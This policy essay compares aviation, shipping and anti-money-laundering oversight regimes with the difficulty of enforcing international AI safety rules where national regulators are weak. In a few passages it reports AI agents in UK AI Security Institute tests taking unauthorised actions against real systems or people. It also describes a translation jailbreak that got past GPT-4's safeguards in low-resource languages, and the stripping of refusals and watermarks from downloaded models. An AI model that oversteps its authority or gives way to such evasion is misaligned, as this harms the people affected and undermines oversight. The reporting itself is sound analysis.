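Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each country certifies its own airlines, and other countries generally accept its certificates. This reliance fails when the certifying country doesn't inspect its airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore audits the regulators. Its auditors ask each government standard questions in eight areas, such as airworthiness and accident investigation. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which its system is satisfactory, as the law firm Deneys (2026) explains.

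The world average score in ICAO's safety audits was 69% in 2025, according to its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Countries did worst at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuing inspections. By the end of 2024, 86 of the 187 audited states had reached 75%, according to an ICAO poster (2025). LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026.

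Every question counts equally toward a country's score, so a good score could hide one dangerous failure. ICAO therefore publishes a separate warning, a "significant safety concern", beside the score. Scores also go out of date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records only 20 audits and related activities in 2025, and at that rate ICAO would need more than nine years to reach all 187 states once. ICAO officials are considering time limits on old results.

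ICAO cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The United States and the European Union supply the sanction.

### Keeping airlines out

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and puts each country in one of two categories. Countries that fall short of ICAO's standards are placed in Category 2, and their airlines cannot start or expand services to the United States. In April 2025, Category 2 consisted of Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and six eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

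The EU goes further and bans airlines. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) lists 154 banned airlines as of June 2026. The EU banned 126 because regulators in 16 countries did not oversee them properly, and the other 28, including 22 Russian airlines, because of their own safety deficiencies. A banned airline can still serve Europe with aircraft and crew leased from an approved one.

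Before banning an airline, the European Commission shows it the evidence and offers it a hearing before a committee of experts from the member states. Inspectors at European airports also check foreign aircraft between flights, which gives the committee evidence independent of the foreign regulator.

The American and EU systems don't always agree. Suriname was in the FAA's top category in April 2025, but by December the EU had banned all of Suriname's airlines. Bangladesh was in the FAA's lower category but not on the EU's air safety list. Both systems still work because the United States and the EU each control their own airports and neither needs the other's consent.

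Thailand had to satisfy two aviation safety assessors, first ICAO and then the FAA. The FAA downgraded it in 2015, partly because it had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. The FAA's final reassessment had still found 36 problems to correct, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) from CAAT, the Thai regulator.

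### Kyrgyzstan's twenty years on the list

European experts visited Kyrgyzstan in September 2006 and found that its regulator could not enforce international standards. Most of the airlines they visited held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main business elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1543/2006* (2006). These airlines had presumably chosen Kyrgyzstan partly because its requirements were light. The EU banned every Kyrgyz airline the following month.

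For much of the next two decades, the ban protected European passengers but did little to improve the Kyrgyz regulator. The final effort began in 2023 with renewed contacts and European technical help. By October 2025, the Kyrgyz agency reported that it had doubled its staff in three core fields, and parliament had adopted a new aviation code. The Commission wanted more from the agency before it would send inspectors, including "an appropriate number of air carriers proportionate to its oversight capacity" (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476*, 2025).

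Kyrgyzstan met that condition by shrinking its airline industry. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the agency reassessed every airline and cut active certificates from 21 to eight (The Times of Central Asia, *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades*, 2026). European inspectors visited in March and made 23 observations, and Kyrgyzstan had resolved 19 of them by the committee's meeting in May. The EU lifted the ban in June. Member states will keep prioritizing inspections of Kyrgyz aircraft, and the EU can restore restrictions if it finds an imminent risk.

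A regulator that cannot hire enough inspectors can instead license fewer companies. The blanket ban may also have made this easier politically, because the better airlines were losing European business over the failings of the worse ones and so had a reason to want a stricter regulator.

An airline that risks losing market access can react much faster than a government. In April 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency audited TAAG, one of two Angolan airlines exempt from the EU's ban on the country's carriers, and then warned that it would suspend TAAG's authorisation. The agency had accepted TAAG's corrective plan by 23 June, less than eight weeks after the warning. That same month the Commission asked Angola's regulator for details of its inspections, and by November the Commission still did not have enough information to judge whether the inspections met international standards.

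None of this proves that the bans prevent crashes. Scheduled flights by larger aeroplanes had only four fatal accidents worldwide in 2025, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO safety report spotlights aviation’s progress and urgent challenge* (2026), and four is too few to compare countries. The Kyrgyz case is better evidence that refusing access can change a regulator than that it saves lives.

### Inspecting the ship itself

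Like the airlines that held Kyrgyz certificates, shipowners can usually choose which country regulates them. Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered and falls under that country's safety inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, most of it owned elsewhere. Critics call such registries flags of convenience. A registry that competes for fees has a reason to be lenient with owners, though some, including Liberia's, have good safety records.

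In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off France and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships in their own ports and share the results. Other regions have since made similar agreements. An inspector who finds a serious fault can detain the ship until the owner repairs it. Inspectors are no more lenient with ships from countries that never ratified the safety treaties, so a government cannot exempt its fleet from the standards by not ratifying.

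The Paris group ranks flags by how often it detains their ships. If a ship under one of the worst flags is detained more than twice in three years, every port in the group refuses it entry for at least three months, and any later ban lasts longer. Inspectors also visit ships with poor records more often, which makes a bad flag expensive for shipowners.

In 2000 the group detained ships in about 9.5% of its 18,559 inspections. Between 2022 and 2024 it detained them in about 4% of roughly 17,000 inspections a year. The drop may partly reflect a 2011 change in how the group selected ships, and stricter international rules that removed many old tankers over the period.

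Research that follows individual ships is more informative. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied inspections by Sweden's maritime authority and estimated that a ship had 63% fewer faults at its next inspection. Some of that drop could be chance, since a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time. Knapp and Franses (2007) linked inspection records to accidents and estimated that an inspection reduced the probability of a very serious accident by about 5%. Each port inspection therefore probably makes a ship modestly safer.

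Port inspection does little about ships that avoid strict ports. Many of the ageing tankers that carry oil for countries under sanctions sail between ports with lax checks, and some fly the flag of a country that never registered them.

### Warning the world's banks

The Group of Seven rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force and its regional partners now assess more than 200 countries and territories on their laws and on results, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers. Countries that have serious gaps but agree to fix them go on a public "grey list". The most dangerous cases go on a much shorter blacklist, which in October 2025 contained Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

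The Task Force cannot fine a country either. Its list puts pressure on a country through its banks, which need accounts with foreign banks to send money abroad. A bank in London that handles payments for a bank in Lagos risks a penalty from its own regulator if the money turns out to be criminal. When Nigeria goes on the list, the London bank asks more questions, charges more or closes the account.

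Estimates of how listing affects financial flows vary widely. In an International Monetary Fund study of 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a listing. For South Africa, that would be around $30 billion a year, which is hard to believe because its large banks already had to satisfy foreign partners. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found in international payment messages that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent the same number. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect on international bank flows. Countries often go on the list when scandals or political trouble are already driving investors away, so researchers may not be able to isolate the effect of listing. The fear of listing may matter more than its average effect, since a finance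 minister cannot know in advance which estimate will apply.

Nigeria and South Africa both joined the grey list in February 2023 and left it on 24 October 2025. South Africa amended five laws and began requiring companies to disclose the people who ultimately own them. The last of the 22 items in its action plan to be finished concerned investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing and complex money laundering. Nigeria set up a similar ownership register, tightened its supervision of banks and other businesses, and had to show that its agencies used financial intelligence to bring more cases. Task Force assessors visited both countries before agreeing to remove them.

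Local police, courts or bank supervisors could reach most of the people these reforms were aimed at. The list gave both governments a reason to use powers they already had, but no new power over a company abroad.

### Poor countries and paperwork

Twelve of the 16 countries whose regulators the EU faults for poor aviation oversight are in Africa. A government that cannot pay inspectors also loses airline revenue, and not only from flights to Europe. Tourists may avoid domestic flights too, since only 8% of Europeans would still book with an airline on the EU's air safety list, according to a survey the European Commission published with its June update. In finance, a migrant sending $100 home can pay more because of faults in a system she has nothing to do with.

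The lists are also uneven. The United States has never been on the grey list, although assessors in 2016 gave it the lowest grade for information on who owns companies. In 2025 it exempted its own companies from a new duty to report their owners, just as Nigeria and South Africa were completing reforms on company ownership. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Those in tax havens were more likely than those in rich countries, including the United States, to demand proper identification.

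The Task Force has accepted part of this criticism. Under criteria it announced in 2024, it concentrates on its own members, high-income countries and those with large financial sectors, and reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Croatia and Monaco have all been on its list. Leaving a dangerous airline off the list of banned carriers would spare its government embarrassment but endanger passengers. That seems a good enough reason to keep the bans, but also to pay for inspectors, since many of the people on these aircraft never fly to Europe.

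Critics also argue that governments learn to produce documents that satisfy foreign assessors, and governments do try. In September 2025, European inspectors in Armenia found checklists that officials had completed without assessing key requirements. The officials had also certified a helicopter company using a checklist for aeroplane crews' working hours. Armenia reported that it had resolved 31 of the inspectors' 58 observations, but the European Commission could not confirm this and kept the ban.

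Inspectors found Armenia's failings because they went there and checked whether practice matched the paperwork. Such visits are expensive, but an assessor who relied on documents alone might well have left Armenia off the list. ICAO evidently sees the same problem, because it has recently trained more than 110 of its auditors to tell whether a formal process affects what people do.

### What an AI model lacks

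All three regimes have a point of entry, something there to examine, and someone able to refuse access.

| | Point of entry | What can be examined | Who can refuse access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Airport | The aircraft, its records and its home regulator | The receiving country's aviation authority |
| Shipping | Harbour | The ship and its crew | Port officials |
| Finance | Account at a foreign bank | The payment and the customer's identity | The foreign bank, under its own regulator's supervision |
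| AI model supplied over the internet | No single one | The model's answers, but usually not its training or internal tests | App stores, payment firms and network operators, usually with no duty to do so |

Of the features these regimes rely on, AI most clearly lacks a point of entry. An aircraft has to land somewhere, but users can reach a model through a website, a phone app or another company's software, and can disguise which country they are in. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can run copies without contacting the developer.

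Officials can test a publicly available AI model from any office, but this gives them less access and control than a port inspector has, who can examine a ship's engine room and hold the ship in port during the inspection.

Other companies could often refuse access to a chatbot. App stores can remove it, card companies can stop its subscriptions, and telecoms companies can block its website. But app stores don't face fines like those that make London banks wary of payments from countries listed for weak money-laundering controls. A small country that wanted an app store to act would be asking for help from another large foreign company, as well as the developer.

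Kyrgyzstan reformed its aviation regulator because its airlines wanted to fly to Europe. That kind of pressure would also be harder to apply to AI, because few countries with weak regulators have AI developers that need access to rich markets. They mostly import their models from richer countries. If the EU listed Ghana for poor AI oversight, Ghanaian start-ups might lose European customers, but the American company whose model they use would lose almost nothing.

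## What weak enforcement would do to an international AI safety regime

An international AI safety regime would consist of rules on AI that many governments agree to enforce. If some of them could not enforce a rule, the damage would depend on the risk it addresses. Failure to enforce a rule on training frontier models would change almost nothing in a country without data centres, but the same country could do serious harm by failing to stop a gang that uses AI to defraud people abroad.

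### Which dangers depend on the weakest member

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each resident maintains the sea wall along their own land. If one resident builds it too low, the sea floods everyone. Flood protection is a weakest-link good, because the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. Other shared benefits depend on total effort, as with cutting carbon emissions, or on the single best effort, as with deflecting an asteroid.

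Scott Barrett later used these categories to explain why some treaties are harder to enforce than others. AI Impacts (2016) reproduced Barrett's table in an essay on AI. The table lists "vessel reflagging" as a weakest-link problem, because shipowners can register their ships wherever the rules are loosest.

Suppose five countries enforce a rule at levels of 90, 90, 90, 90 and 10 out of 100. If protection depends on the weakest country, everyone gets 10. If it depends on total effort, everyone gets the average, 74. If it depends on the best effort, everyone gets 90. A donor who can raise one country's level by 10 points should help the weakest country if protection depends on the weakest, and one of the strongest if it depends on the best effort. If it depends on total effort, helping any of the five has the same effect.

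AI Impacts treats technical safety research as a best-effort good, because one country can do the work for everyone. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For those incidents, the problem was getting developers to use the methods.

| Danger | Who has to enforce | Effect of one weak member |
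|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a dangerous model | States that host developers or large numbers of chips | Small, unless developers can move there |
| Criminals misuse a model | Every state that criminals could work from | It can become a base for attacks on other countries |
| A bank or hospital uses a faulty system | The state where it is used | Mostly harms its own residents |
| A fault appears in many countries | As many states as possible | Others get the warning later |

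The number of states matters a great deal for weakest-link goods. If four host states each had a 99% chance of stopping a dangerous training run, and all four had to succeed, they would do so 96% of the time (0.99<sup>4</sup>). If a hundred states had to succeed, the figure would be 37%.

Rules on training could therefore work with very few member countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. The United States and China might be such a group. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the two countries agree most strongly that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. It also describes a proposal to set the threshold for international rules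 at roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of training compute, which few developers outside those two countries could reach.

States can agree on rules in principle and still be far from enforcing them. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the American scheme for giving the government access to models before release is voluntary. Training rules are also only as effective as the weakest enforcement among the host states. If China enforced a limit and the United States did not, perfect compliance by Kenya would make no difference.

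### Whether companies or computing move to lax states

Shipowners and airlines have looked for lenient regulators, so AI developers might too, though the location of data centres gives little sign of it so far. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites a count of more than 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa, where binding AI rules are rare. This shows that lax rules are not enough to attract computing, which also needs cheap power, good networks and capital. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the United States adopted strict rules, because few developers have faced such rules yet.

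Malaysia's data centres serve many Chinese customers, which suggests that computing moves when a rule is burdensome enough. But the American export rule denied Chinese companies the chips altogether, whereas most AI safety rules only add to developers' costs. The 32,000 chips for a 90-day training run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $960 million at $30,000 each. A developer would be unlikely to move them to avoid $5 million of testing. It might move them if a regulator could delay a release by six months, since a rival could take its customers in the meantime.

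Moving also does not exempt a developer from rules that apply where a product is sold, such as the EU's AI Act. A regime could therefore limit relocation by tying its rules to large markets. This would not stop a developer that planned to use a dangerous model itself, for theft for example, rather than sell it.

### Harms that nobody records

Direct evidence of unseen harm is hard to find, but there is good evidence that many governments would miss it. Some jurisdictions have no duty to report AI incidents. In all the others, Schwab and colleagues found that each reporting duty covers only what a single organisation controls, so nobody has to report a fault that shows up only across several models or customers.

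A lack of incident reports does not mean that no harm is occurring. The drug reactions behind Tanzania's sudden rise in reports had presumably been happening all along. In a recent AI example, Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute found them because it was watching its own tests closely, and most governments have nobody to do that work.

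Missing reports also slow down warnings for everyone else. Suppose a fault in a widely used model injures ten people a week worldwide, and analysts need 20 reports to recognise the pattern. If every country reported, that would take two weeks. If the countries with 80% of the victims reported nothing, it would take ten weeks. Incident data is therefore closer to a total-effort good than a weakest-link one, because warnings are delayed only a little when a few countries don't report but a lot when most don't.

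### Weaker versions where the law is weaker

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the clearest evidence that safeguards can differ by country. In January 2026, in response to the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, Musk's social network X stopped all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. But it blocked the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by DW. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) describes the editing restriction as limited by country too. On either account, a woman's protection from Grok depended partly on her country's law.

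The outcome there depended on whether a country had a law, which even a state with weak regulators can pass. The company may have expected little enforcement in some of the places where it blocked the images, but it seems to have found the law easy to follow anyway. Countries without such a law got less protection.

A model can also be less safe in some countries without anyone intending it. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated dangerous requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time. Developers have improved their safeguards since, but one that tests mainly in English and other European languages could still miss such a gap. A regulator in a country where people speak Hausa might be the first with a reason to test for one.

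### Whether strict European rules protect other countries

If developers sold one product everywhere, countries with weak regulators could benefit from strict rules elsewhere. This is the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because it is cheaper than running two systems. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected this effect to be particularly likely for large American companies whose systems the AI Act would class as high-risk.

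Christoph (2026), in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, is more doubtful, according to Schwab and colleagues' summary. To comply with European privacy law, companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, so they had no reason to keep a weaker system for other markets. But much of the AI Act requires documents, such as risk assessments and disclosures. A company can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers the full set of documents and everyone else the minimum. The second set costs little because the company has already paid for the expensive part.

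Iradukunda (2025), in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to build safety measures into the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so Iradukunda expects the code to become the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI had signed by August 2025 and Google had said it would, but Meta had not. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU AI Act.

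The two disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models whose developers have to change the model to comply. Whether a safeguard reaches other countries then depends on whether it is part of the model. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with weapons, it will probably refuse in Ghana too. A filter that checks requests before they reach the model is easier to switch off by country. A risk assessment sent to Brussels may never reach Ghana.

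Anthropic's response to the EU's labelling rules supports both sides. Its newer models put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text they write, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the marks apply "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". But checking text for the watermark requires a detector, and Anthropic gives access to kinds of organisation that the EU's transparency code covers, including regulators, the media, researchers and "EU civil society groups". A rights group in Nairobi would therefore receive watermarked text but might not be able to check it.

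The watermark is also only one example, and Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may have applied it worldwide because serving a different model in each region takes a lot of computing power. That would still be a Brussels effect, but it could disappear if regional versions needed less computing power. Other companies have responded differently. OpenAI has so far focused on marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

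Other governments have been slow to copy the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* describes Peru as an exception, but reports doubts about whether Peru can oversee the law it passed. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like governments experimenting and learning from each other. A country with a weak regulator would probably benefit less from a copied statute than from a safeguard built into the model, because the safeguard works without a local regulator.

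The EU's rules can protect people in other countries only if the EU enforces them at home. It gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so there is little record to judge. Iradukunda warns that the AI Office has too few resources for its job and that companies may end up taking the lead in how the code is applied.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that people use a model through its developer. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, and users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. Many text watermarks nudge the model's choice of words as it writes, and someone running their own copy can usually turn that step off.

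Rules on access to closed models therefore give defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new model can find security flaws in hospital software, and its developer allows only vetted customers to use it. If a downloadable model with the same ability appears six months later, the restriction has given hospitals six months to fix the flaws. A hospital that needs 18 months is still exposed for a year, and no regulator can protect it by supervising the original developer.

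Downloadable models also return control to a few states, because a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights and usually only its home government could stop it. Nobody can recall the copies after publication, so if one host state allows the release of a dangerous model, every other country is exposed to the risk. The regime's protection then depends on the most permissive country that hosts a capable developer, which could be a rich country with an excellent regulator.

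Downloadable models also have some advantages for weak regulators. A university in Nairobi can test one in Swahili without permission. The model does not change between tests, so a second laboratory can repeat them, which is difficult with a service that the developer keeps updating. And if a local bank runs its own copy, the regulator can take action against the bank, which has an address and a licence in the country even if the developer has neither.

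### Whether excluded states withdraw their support

Countries that had no part in writing the rules might refuse to enforce them, or to share information with the countries that wrote them. They have some reason for resentment. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the 2024 AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. Five were Latin American and the other six were rich. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part, according to Schwab and colleagues.

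Later events do not fit the prediction well. Cameroon and Ghana joined the treaty's committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final, so exclusion did not make them lose interest. But observing costs little and does not show whether they would spend scarce money on enforcement. Cai and Guan expect poorer countries to cooperate loosely on particular subjects, such as affordable computing and data in local languages, rather than act as a bloc. Governments may therefore be most likely to withdraw support quietly. One could sign the rules but give them no budget, which would be hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity.

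A regime could offer such governments something in return. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety research project that would publish its safety findings but license other valuable inventions cheaply to member states. Cai and Guan want a fund to help countries test models and supervise what their governments buy, which would also do more for enforcement than inviting those countries to another conference.

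### Governing deployment instead of development

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies build models. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code is a very effective tool. But he thinks that if a rule seriously burdened a developer, the company would ask the US government for help, and the EU would probably give way. He sees even less hope for "red lines" agreed at the United Nations, which cannot force a major power to comply. European privacy law took hold while few politicians were paying attention, an advantage that AI regulation no longer has.

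Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. It lets American opponents portray AI safety as a foreign plan to control American companies, and it uses up influence that governments need for their own problems, such as criminals who target poorly defended countries and the loss of jobs to foreign companies that these governments cannot tax. He thinks these countries should invest in defences against misuse and in using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise argue that adopting AI is the race such countries can win.

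This fits the evidence from Nigeria and Kenya in one respect, since regulators there had more power over companies that needed something from them. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer made a similar case in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (2024), arguing that even small countries can regulate deployers, which are numerous and local and have an interest in their competitors obeying the law too. They expect regulators to find it easier to hire people who understand applications than people who understand frontier models. They may be too hopeful, given how many of Kenya's digital lenders operated without a licence.

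Hacker and colleagues disagree with Leicht about developers. They want countries to form coalitions and influence technical standards, because a deployer cannot remove every danger from a model that somebody else built. Each country's standards body usually has one vote, and companies that follow the standards recognised under the AI Act are presumed to comply with it. The vote is easy to get, but a country also needs engineers who can attend the meetings and follow the argument, and weak regulators have few to spare.

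Oladimeji objects that Leicht is really writing about places like Canada, the EU and the UK, which have working institutions and enough economic weight for others to notice their interests. Nigeria has more than 200 million people but almost no part in deciding how AI is governed, and advising it to govern deployment does not give it the inspectors it would need. This is a fair criticism of the advice as a complete plan, but it applies even more strongly to governing development, which needs scarcer experts and more leverage.

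Leicht's argument is weakest where there is no local deployer. If a Nigerian uses an American chatbot directly, the only company to regulate is the developer. Leicht is probably right that Nigeria could not make that company retrain its model. But Nigeria might still get smaller concessions, such as a local contact or a copy of an incident report sent to Brussels, because they would cost the developer too little to be worth contesting.

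In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Leicht discussed the more ambitious idea of several of these countries building frontier models together. He thinks it probably won't happen. If it did, these countries would gain power over a developer, and more countries would have to join the regime for its rules on training to work.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system modelled partly on aviation and anti-money-laundering controls. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they oversee AI. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

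Certifying countries whose AI laws met a common standard, and refusing AI products from the rest, would put pressure on any state that wanted to sell AI abroad, including a lax one that had attracted developers. Each government could still write its own laws so long as they met the standard. But the states that matter most are also the hardest to punish, because a country that refused American products containing AI would lose much of its software. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since customs officers cannot tell which model a company used to design a car. Withdrawing a certificate from a country that only imports AI would not punish the foreign developer, so a fair system would ask less of such countries than of those that train models.

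No government appears to have adopted the proposal. The United States does withhold chips from some countries, but for national security reasons. The United Nations would be an obvious organization to host a certifier. In August 2025 its General Assembly decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither has the job of certifying countries or the power to punish them. They could still help develop the standard by giving poorer countries evidence and a place to speak.

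### Borrowed tests and shared regulators

A weak regulator could also rely on another country's tests, as small medicines agencies do. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the documents the AI Act requires allow regulators in other countries to check a developer's safety claims. However, the Act gives foreign regulators no right to see these documents, so they can check the claims only if the developer or the EU agrees to share them.

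Information could also go the other way. Iradukunda suggests that countries keep their own records of serious incidents, using the same categories as the EU's code, and send them to the AI Office. The office can demand information from a developer, test the model itself, and restrict it on the European market or withdraw it. A record of harm in Kenya could then lead the office to issue an order that might also change the model for Kenyans. Iradukunda cautions that the richer partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements, and the AI Office has no duty to act on harm in Kenya.

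Governments have made the most progress on shared testing. In 2024, ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU and Kenya, launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Membership gives Kenya access to other institutes' methods, but neither the network nor most of its members' institutes can give orders to a developer. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, eleven jurisdictions have set up evaluation bodies, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Domestic law could give the others that power without a treaty.

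The AI Office is also the main working example of a regional AI regulator. Because of it, 27 countries don't each have to hire experts on frontier models. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* proposes a joint framework for the African Union and the EU, but Africa has no equivalent office. If 54 African countries each paid $100,000 a year, a fifth of the median data protection authority's budget in 2018, they would raise $5.4 million. Hacker and colleagues put the AI Office's planned budget at €46.5 million. With $5.4 million, an African office could hire a few good engineers to test models in local languages and read foreign evaluations, but probably not to repeat those evaluations. Governments would also have to hand over some power to the office, which can take years. The African Medicines Agency got its first director-general six years after its treaty.

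### Joint conditions on market access

Countries that have little leverage over AI developers individually could gain more by setting the same condition for entry to their markets. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year, and the developer earns $4 million a year in each of ten countries. If only one country required the safeguard, the developer would leave that market rather than pay. If all ten refused entry without it, leaving would lose the developer $40 million a year, so it would pay. Six countries would be enough, because the developer earns $24 million a year in them, so the group could tolerate four members that never enforced the condition.

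Keeping six governments in the group would be difficult. Each would prefer that the others block the service while its own citizens keep it, and the developer could try to persuade one or two to drop out by offering free access or a new data centre. The group would also have to choose a condition that officials can check cheaply, because otherwise the developer could promise the safeguard and not deliver it.

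Grok is a small test case. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block it, Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported on 12 January in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. X announced its restrictions two days later. The two governments had not set a joint condition, and California opened an investigation on the day of the announcement, so nobody can say how much the two governments achieved on their own. The blocks did show that countries without a frontier developer will sometimes block a chatbot, which makes future threats to do so more believable.

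Government purchasing would be an easier place to start, because a ministry can refuse to pay a supplier that doesn't comply. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI specifies what evidence suppliers must produce, according to Schwab and colleagues. Several African governments could put the same clause in their contracts, asking for results from tests in local languages and prompt notice of serious incidents. This would cover only what governments buy, but a developer that had produced test results for one ministry would have little reason to withhold them from another.
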